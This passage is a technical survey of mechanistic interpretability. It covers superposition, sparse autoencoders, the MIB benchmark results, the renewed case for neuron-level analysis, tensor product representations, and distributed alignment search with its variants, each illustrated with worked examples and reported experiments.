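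Searching a network one neuron at a time is feasible. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of interventions, pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up in one run and down in another while the model answered "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Because the interventions pushed neurons to artificial values on a single prompt, they show that a neuron can affect the answer, but not which variable it holds.

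There are too many sets of neurons to test one by one. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs of MLP neurons, and a single hidden state has about $10^{1233}$ possible sets of dimensions. Researchers therefore learn a set through training. Desiderata-based masking, for example, trains an on–off switch for each dimension so that the network's output after swapping the "on" dimensions matches the high-level model's output as often as possible.

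### Polysemanticity and superposition

A privileged axis can represent more than one concept. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If the high-level variable is "the image contains a cat", replacing this neuron's value with its value from a source image of a car could set the variable to the wrong value.

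The leading explanation was superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let their directions be

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

and let a later layer read each concept by taking the dot product of the state with the concept's direction and applying a ReLU. If only $B$ is present, the state is (−0.5, 0.866), and the readings for $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 0, 1 and 0. The other two concepts also read correctly when they appear alone, so two numbers have stored three concepts. The cost appears when concepts occur together. With $A$ and $B$ both present, the state is (0.5, 0.866) and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme is therefore cheap only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

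Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so we cannot set them one at a time as we can with separate cells. Suppose $B$ is present in the base and $A$ in the source, and we replace the first number of the base's state with the source's. The state becomes (1, 0.866). The reading for $A$ is now 1, as intended, but the reading for $B$ has dropped from 1 to 0.25, even though we swapped along exactly the right direction for $A$.

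If superposition is common, the natural units are directions. Some methods use a high-level model to find them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a rotation of the hidden state so that a few rotated dimensions hold a given variable from that model. Other methods look for all the directions at once, and researchers interpret them afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave over

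A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, belongs to the second group. It is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum of many learned directions:

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon(h)$$

The features $f_i$ are the weights, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $e_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are other learned parameters. $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is its error. Training minimises the squared size of $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty on the features' activations that pushes most of them to zero.

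Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

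The same paper compared features with neurons by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe randomly chosen features and MLP neurons and then use the descriptions to predict their activations on new text. The predictions were more accurate for features on average, and for a while this seemed a good reason to prefer features to neurons.

The comparison tested how well a short description predicts when a unit is active, not whether swapping the unit is like swapping a variable. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also point out that such scores can be high even on random structure. They argue that training an SAE establishes that its features form a sparse basis with low reconstruction error, but not that they are the only set of concepts that would fit.

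An intervention also has to do something with $\varepsilon$. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, so up to 35% of it was in the error. Consider a hidden state of three numbers and an SAE whose two features read off the first two. The base is (3, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 2, −1). We want to swap the first feature, which goes from 3 to 0:

| Treatment of the error | Resulting hidden state |
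|---|---|
| Drop it | (0, 0, 0) |
| Keep the base's error | (0, 0, 1) |
| Take the source's error | (0, 0, −1) |

If a later layer depends on the third number, one feature swap can produce three different outputs.

Dropping the error means that even a swap between two identical inputs, which should do nothing, changes the hidden state. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best SAEs of the day into a language model's residual stream reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that this could look mild in papers because they reported the rise in prediction error on a linear scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

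Keeping the base's error avoids that damage. The swap is then

$$h' = h + \big(f_i(\text{source}) - f_i(\text{base})\big)\, d_i$$

which has the same form as swapping an MLP neuron. In the three-concept example, a perfect SAE would describe the base as "$A$: 0, $B$: 1", and this swap would give (0.5, 0.866), exactly the state for $A$ and $B$ together. With an imperfect SAE, however, the error is part of the remainder. Any information about the variable that the SAE failed to capture stays at its base value, and can work against the swap. Taking the source's error has the opposite problem, because the error may bring in information about other variables.

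### The units compared on the same tasks

*MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) has a track in which researchers submit units for a given high-level variable and the benchmark scores them with swaps. Its first results compare five kinds of unit:

- whole hidden vectors
- selected dimensions, which a learned mask picks out
- selected principal components, the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most
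- selected SAE features, from public SAEs for the models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B
- subspaces that DAS learns for the variable

The task with the clearest design is multiple choice. The high-level model first finds the position of the correct option (first to fourth) and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base has options A to D with the correct one in fourth place, and the source has options K, P, R and T with the correct one in second place. Swapping the position variable should produce B, the base's letter in second place, while swapping the answer variable should produce P. Neither original run outputs B, so copying the source's answer cannot produce the right output for the position swap. The benchmark uses simple questions about an object's colour, which the prompt answers, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset.

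Another task is two-digit addition, with a variable for carrying the one. The base 17 + 25 needs a carry and the source 30 + 47 does not, so swapping this variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third task, RAVEL, asks about a city's continent, country or language. A swap should change one attribute without changing the others, and half the test prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. The last task is the one with Mary and John.

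These results for Llama-3.1 8B are interchange intervention accuracies in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Unit | ARC: position | ARC: answer letter | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Selected dimensions | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
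| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Selected SAE features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole hidden vector | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

The 100% for whole vectors on the answer letter is easy to reach. Late in the network, the hidden state at the last token holds the letter the model is about to output, so replacing all of it copies the source's answer, which is the correct prediction in this column. The position column is a better test. Whole vectors still reach 72% there, which suggests that at some layer the last token's state holds the position before the network has looked up the letter.

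DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable that *MIB* scores by accuracy. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues report that every method performs at chance. They conclude that directions are generally better units than single dimensions. But DAS fits its directions to the high-level model, while the mask only picks from a fixed list, so some of the gap may come from DAS's extra freedom. The gap is only two points at the best layer for ARC's position variable.

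In all 16 comparisons that include them, the SAE features have a lower average score than selected dimensions. For the position variable, even their best layer scored below the best whole-vector swap, on both question sets and in both models. A mask that selected every SAE feature would match a whole-vector swap, apart from the reconstruction error. So either that error contains something that matters for the position, or training the mask selected a bad set of features. The benchmark covers only a handful of variables, all chosen in advance by humans, and the SAE features may suit other variables better.

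No convincing carry variable turned up in any of the units. These models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures. Mueller and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### The renewed case for neurons

The selected dimensions in *MIB* are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the architecture. MLP neurons should be better candidates for units, and several groups returned to them in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

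In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped find the circuit first used to argue for superposition, in which the signal from a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from those neurons. Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 to the model's architecture. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

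The essay's main evidence for language models is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count poles instead of neurons. An MLP neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is one pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4% or so. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

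That jump partly reflects better tools and newer models, and partly how one defines a single job. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as growth from a single idea, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one sets such thresholds and how many weak activations one includes.

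*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly avoids this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. The study, published by Anthropic, uses the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how small changes to the residual stream at one layer change the final layer on average, then translates that effect into tokens (Elie, *J-space, open models*).

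A neuron can be active on inputs that have little in common and still have the same effect on the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of a gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but this doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others.

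Their results on facts are at least as important for causal abstraction. They found that they usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A variable can therefore be spread across many neurons even when each neuron has a single role. Finding an alignment then still means searching over sets of neurons, though the neurons in them are easier to interpret. In the companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors single neurons add to the residual stream can steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

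*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them per token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

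The sparsity figure may not be typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's experiment, which left one always-active MLP untouched. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

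Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features as units for a swap. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so there is no reconstruction error. Nobody in this group has yet reported a test like *MIB*'s with MLP neurons as candidates for the variables of a stated algorithm. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats decomposing models into components as its main focus. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

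### Role–filler pairs

Analyses that use neurons, directions or SAE features as units all treat a hidden state as a list of concepts, each present to some degree. Such a list is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". For example, if "cats" has the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" has (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in either order.

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve this by multiplying each item (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role). Let the role of subject be (1, 0) and the role of object be (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a small table for each pair, and the tables add up:

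$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

(The verb would add a third table, which is the same in both sentences.) In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks arrive at this scheme without anyone building it in. They fitted the equation

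$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to a network's hidden states, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are learned vectors for fillers and roles, $\otimes$ is the multiplication above, and $W$ and $b$ turn the resulting table into a vector of the right size. Then they replaced the hidden states with the equation's values and checked the network's answers.

For lists of three to five words from a vocabulary of 300, the best scheme has 12 roles, one for each combination of distance from the start and from the end. The equation can then represent 3,600 role-filler pairs with only 312 role and filler vectors, but the researcher has to guess the roles. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. The best scheme gave each word a task-specific role and treated each token's hidden state as also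 storing all the words before it. When they replaced every hidden state for the variable part of the input, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

To change one pair, the researchers subtract its vector and add another:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r)$$

This is closely related to an interchange intervention but isn't one, because the new values come from the fitted equation instead of a source run. Everything else keeps its base value, including whatever the equation failed to fit. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the filler 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Changing a role moves an item, so "the economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes a sentence about polite economists. Moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases and moving a prepositional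 phrase in 89%. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

Most of these edits change many hidden states, because each token's state also stores the earlier words. Editing only the changed word's own state worked almost as well when the filler changed, but much less well when the role changed. So in GPT-OSS a word's identity is fairly local, but its place in the structure is spread over many tokens, and a swap at one position would leave most of that information unchanged.

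McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network simply has a separate direction for each pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", which an SAE could also find. They withheld some pairs when they fitted the equation, such as the letter C in third place, and then used the equation on inputs that contain those pairs. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the fit would not show where the withheld letters belong, and with three of them missing even the best guess would be right one time in six. The equation did far better than that for most of the small networks they had trained on lists of letters, and for the hidden states that language models compute at the full stop after a list or sentence.

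## Learning a unit by rotating the hidden state

A hidden state can encode a variable perfectly even though no neuron, and no set of neurons, holds that variable on its own. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$y_1 = 0.940\,x_1 + 0.342\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

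The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs True if the score $1.282\,y_1 + 0.598\,y_2$ equals 2. This score equals $x_1 + x_2$, so all four answers are correct.

The algorithm has two variables, V1 and V2, one for each input. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). If V1 takes its value from the source and V2 keeps its value from the base, both variables are True, so the answer should be True, although both original runs give False.

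| Run | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | 0.342 | 0.940 | 1 | False |
| Source (1, 0) | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | False |
| Base, with $y_1$ from the source | 0.940 | 0.940 | 1.766 | False |
| Base, with $y_2$ from the source | 0.342 | −0.342 | 0.234 | False |
| Base, with one rotated coordinate from the source | 1.282 | 0.598 | 2 | True |

Swapping either neuron alone fails, and swapping both reproduces the source run. For the last row, we rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. We then replace the base's first coordinate with the source's to get (1, 1), and rotate the result forward by 20 degrees.

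Loosening the strict test (a score of exactly 2) would not eliminate the failed swaps. Suppose we align V1 with $y_1$ and answer True for any score above some threshold. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), the answer should be True and the score is 1.562. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), the answer should be False and the score is 1.643. Because the second score is higher, no threshold gives the right answer in both cases.

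Trained networks behave the same way. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to read some number of items and then produce the same number of responses. In one network with 20 neurons, two neurons tracked the count closely. Swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the errors followed no pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single learned coordinate that mixes the neurons gave the predicted behaviour 82.6% of the time in a network of the same kind and size.

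### Distributed alignment search, step by step

We know the right angle for the AND network because its designers chose it. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed learning the rotation by gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), repeats these steps:

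1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Multiply both by a matrix $Q$ to get their rotated coordinates.
3. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate back, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare its output with the algorithm's answer when the variable takes its source value.
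6. Adjust $Q$ to make that answer more likely. The network's weights and the algorithm stay as they are.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, writes the swapped state as

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h_b + D\,Q h_s\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones, which mark the coordinates to replace, and zeros elsewhere. $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that its rows $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The formula then simplifies to

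$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(q_i \cdot h_s - q_i \cdot h_b\big)\, q_i$$

This has the same form as swapping $k$ MLP neurons or SAE features, except that training chooses the directions. The remainder is the component of the hidden state orthogonal to those $k$ directions, and it keeps its base value.

IIA counts each swap as right or wrong, so a tiny change to $Q$ usually leaves it unchanged and gives training nothing to follow. DAS therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability $p$ that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap:

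$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(H_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) \;\big|\; b,\; h \leftarrow h'\big)$$

Because DAS fits the unit to examples, it can overfit them. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, a DAS unit fitted to 16 examples had an IIA of 100% on those examples and 68.8% on new ones. The study used 128 examples instead. A DAS score therefore means little unless it is measured on swaps that weren't used for fitting.

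### What the researcher still chooses

DAS learns the directions, but the researcher chooses the layer, the token position, $k$, and which high-level variables to align together.

Researchers usually choose a layer and position by trying many. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which looks for the inputs on which an alignment holds, trains DAS separately for every candidate layer and token. Rotating the states of all tokens together would remove the need to choose a position, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues calculate that for BERT this would take a matrix of about 15.4 billion numbers.

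Researchers choose $k$ in several ways. *Bucketing the Good Apples* sets it to 1 because its variables have only two values. Grant, Goodman and McClelland usually tried both $k = 16$ and half the dimensions of the hidden state, and kept whichever worked better. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which compares a new method with DAS, copies the sizes from the DAS baseline in the *MIB* benchmark so that both methods use the same number of dimensions. It also scores a random subspace of the same size to show how much of a result comes from size alone.

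To align two variables together, a researcher learns a single rotation and assigns each variable its own block of the rotated coordinates. The two units are then orthogonal, so the researcher can set both at once from different sources. If the researcher runs DAS separately for each variable, the two units may overlap, and swapping one may then alter the other.

### How size and layer changed the first results

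Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks they trained on hierarchical equality. They aligned the two equality relations together. The table gives IIA in percent, where chance is 50%.

| Neurons per layer | $k$ for each relation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88 | 51 | 50 |
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 54 | 50 |
| 16 | 8 | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| 32 | 2 | 93 | 63 | 49 |
| 32 | 4 | 97 | 63 | 49 |
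| 32 | 16 | 99 | 67 | 53 |

These scores come from the best of three training runs and were measured on the pairs used for fitting, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, the best group of neighbouring neurons reached only 60% in layer 1, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73%.

The layer mattered far more than $k$. The most likely reason is that by layer 2 the network has mostly combined the two relations into an answer, so there are no longer two separate relations to swap. Within layer 1, a single dimension was not quite enough even though an equality relation has only two values, so choosing $k = 1$ for a two-valued variable is a guess that needs testing.

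When $k$ is 8 in a layer of 16, or 16 in a layer of 32, the two units fill the whole layer. A score of 99–100% then means the layer divides almost perfectly into one part for each relation. Swaps in language models are rarely like this, because most of the hidden state usually belongs to no variable in the algorithm.

A large unit can also hold more than the variable it is aligned with. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained on the entailment task with sentences that differ in one word. They aligned 256 of the 768 dimensions in layer 9 with the relation between the two words and another 256 with negation, and IIA was 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside the word-relation unit to find the identity of one of the words, and IIA was 98%. So the unit seems to store the two words, and later layers can compute the relation from them. The same test on the equality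 networks gave 51%, so those units seem to hold the relation itself.

DAS can find apparent structure in untrained networks if the hidden layer is large enough. In tests on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task, DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small. IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a larger space contains more accidental structure.

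### Learning the size of the unit

The simplest way to learn the size is to leave the axes alone and train a mask. Each neuron gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the swapped state is

$$h' = (1 - m) \circ h_b + m \circ h_s$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts the mask, and rounding then makes every entry 0 or 1. The number of ones is the size of the unit. But a mask over neurons can't find a rotated variable. The 20-degree network has only four possible masks, and all four give the wrong answer for the swap in the first table.

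Boundless DAS learns a rotation and a size together. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced it because plain DAS on a state of 1,024 dimensions should in principle run once for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number, so they replace $k$ with boundaries that can sit anywhere along the list of rotated coordinates. Coordinate $i$ gets the mask value

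$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_{\text{left}}}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{right}} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The temperature $\beta$ sets how blurred the boundaries are. Suppose the right boundary is at 2.5. With $\beta = 1$, the second factor is 0.62 for coordinate 2 and 0.38 for coordinate 3, so training can feel the effect of moving the boundary. With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are 0.993 and 0.007. Training lowers $\beta$ gradually, and the final test uses masks of exactly 0 and 1.

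Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and the model had to output whether the amount was in the range. They compared four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. One checks the amount against the lower limit and another checks it against both limits. The IIA of these two matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy of 85%. The third stores the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a whole. Their IIA peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

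Boundless DAS removes only one of the manual choices. Researchers still search layers by hand, and Wu and colleagues tried seven of Alpaca's 32. For simplicity, they also required units for different variables to be the same size. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how searching layers by hand can mislead. It studies texts such as one in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model might look up the technician's stated pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or fall back on a stereotype.

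Trinley and colleagues trained Boundless DAS at every second layer and kept the layer with the highest IIA for each of these three hypotheses. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the look-up hypothesis scored 100% at its best layer, but on datasets built to separate the hypotheses, DAS at the chosen layer reached only 52–60%. They point out that the data for the layer search were mixed, so one hypothesis could score well just because it agreed with another.

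They also froze each learned rotation and tested it on the other datasets. Gemma's rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 99% on the dataset designed to isolate that hypothesis and 12% and 0% on the other two, as expected if the unit is specific to that hypothesis. Across the models, the rotations for the look-up and stereotype hypotheses tended to succeed and fail together, so they probably pick out largely the same subspace.

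### Directions that are not at right angles

A rotation assumes that different variables lie along directions at right angles, and a network has no obligation to arrange them that way. The AND network whose neurons each carry a trace of the other input shows what happens when it doesn't:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

Turning on the first input adds (0.45, 0.05) to the hidden state, and turning on the second adds (0.05, 0.5). These directions are about 78 degrees apart. The network outputs True only when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, but swapping $h_1$ from (True, False) into the base (False, True) gave a sum of only 0.95. Rotation barely helps, because a one-dimensional rotated swap can raise the sum to at most 0.951.

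An invertible linear map doesn't have to preserve right angles. Here we can use the map that undoes the network's weights:

$$z_1 = 2.247\,h_1 - 0.225\,h_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.225\,h_1 + 2.022\,h_2$$

On every input, $z_1$ equals the first input and $z_2$ the second. Setting $z_1$ from 0 to 1 and mapping back adds (0.45, 0.05) to the base state. The sum becomes 1.05, and the network outputs True. All 32 swaps now match, although the network's weights have not changed. The earlier IIA of 81% therefore depended on both the network and the neuron alignment.

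For a general linear map $X$, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + X^{-1} D X\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Unlike DAS, this method reads the network state along one direction and changes it along another. In the example, $z_1$ is read along (2.247, −0.225) but written along (0.45, 0.05). Units may then overlap in neuron space, so that changing one variable moves the state partly along the direction of another.

Grant and colleagues tested both kinds of map on their counting networks. One candidate program keeps a variable for the current phase and a single count that goes up with each item and down with each response. The other keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they are equal. The table shows IIA in percent for the GRU, a type of recurrent network. Items and responses use different tokens in one version of the task and the same token in the other.

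| Variable | Different tokens, rotation | Different tokens, linear map | Shared token, rotation | Shared token, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | 95 | 99 | 37 | 99 |
| Phase | 94 | 99 | 37 | 99 |
| Count of items | 48 | 92 | 25 | 97 |
| Count of responses | 42 | 92 | 40 | 98 |

With different tokens, rotations fit the single-count program clearly better, while linear maps fit both programs well and so distinguish them much less. With a shared token, rotations fit neither program, and linear maps fit both. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because the single count is the number of items minus the number of responses, and a linear map can build one variable out of others in this way. They do not conclude that the shared-token networks contain a count and a phase in the same sense as the networks with different tokens.

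Linear maps still cannot fit every program. A third program, which moves towards a fixed endpoint in steps whose size depends on the number of items, reached 72% in a network trained with different tokens and 89% in one trained with a shared token. But the extra freedom of linear maps makes a good fit easier to find and less informative about which algorithm the network uses.

The *MIB* benchmark's format already allows such maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which teams submitted a map, its inverse and a list of the dimensions that hold the variable. Both entries extended DAS, one with a non-linear map.

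### A large unit that failed to transfer

*MIB* found no convincing variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to look for a carry variable in longer sums, in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had preference training and reinforcement learning.

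Dalton chose pairs of four-digit sums in which swapping a carry should change exactly one digit. For example, the base might be 1234 + 1321 = 2555 and the source 4118 + 2217 = 6335. The ones digit is 5 in both answers, but only the source carries a one into the tens column. Adding that carry to the base should change its answer to 2565. Neither original run outputs 2565, so a unit with no effect would score zero.

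The search covered four layers and two token positions, with 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for tuning. For both versions, Dalton selected layer 7, just before the model computes the digit in question, and then tested the result on 64 new pairs.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning only | All training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the unit, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
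| Predicted answer on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged on held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The units fill about half of the hidden state. Swapping them is a large intervention, since swapping a random subspace of that size would, on average, transfer about half of the squared difference between base and source. In the fine-tuned version, the swap often damaged digits that should have stayed the same and produced the right answer only once in 64 attempts. The size of the units is therefore no evidence that half the state represents the carry. If the boundary started near the middle, it may have stayed there because nothing in training moved it.

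A large unit also gives training many free parameters. Specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional state takes $k(d-k)$ numbers. With a 4,096-dimensional state, this is 4,095 for one dimension and about 4.2 million for 2,137 dimensions, far more than the 1,024 training pairs can determine. The low tuning scores could therefore have either of two explanations. DAS may have found a subspace that worked only on the training pairs, or it may have failed on those pairs too, which would suggest poor optimisation or the wrong location.

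Despite these results, the models may still have information about carries. Dalton trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from a hidden state. At the end of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the hidden state along a probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer, so the models may not use the carry in the form that the probes detect. Dalton lists other possible explanations, including that the carry is spread over several tokens or layers, that it is encoded non-linearly, and that the models don't add by carrying at all.

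When DAS fails to find a variable, swapping the whole hidden state can help explain why. In two-layer transformers trained on the counting task, Grant and colleagues found that DAS could transfer the running count only 11–13% of the time. They then replaced the entire hidden state at one token position, and in networks trained with different tokens the output still followed the base input about 96% of the time. These transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so no rotation of that one state could have isolated a running count.

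In a similar check, Dalton screened every layer boundary with spans of one, two and eight tokens, then replaced the whole hidden states of the eight tokens before the target digit at layer 27. On 64 new pairs, this never produced the predicted answer, and the other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases. A badly fitted rotation is therefore a less likely explanation than the choice of location or the assumption that the models store a carry, although a learned partial swap can sometimes have an effect that a whole-state swap does not.

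## How far the choice of units is arbitrary

When a search for a unit fails, as Dalton's search for a carry variable did, the variable may still exist elsewhere or in another form. A successful search leaves open whether another choice would have scored just as well. This can happen in three ways. Two networks can carry out the same computation in different coordinates, several units in one network can fit the same algorithm, and several algorithms can fit the same network.

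### One computation in many coordinate systems

Every component of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix of weights and adds its result back through another. Suppose we replace every vector $x$ in the stream with $Rx$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix, and adjust the weights to compensate:

$$W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}$$

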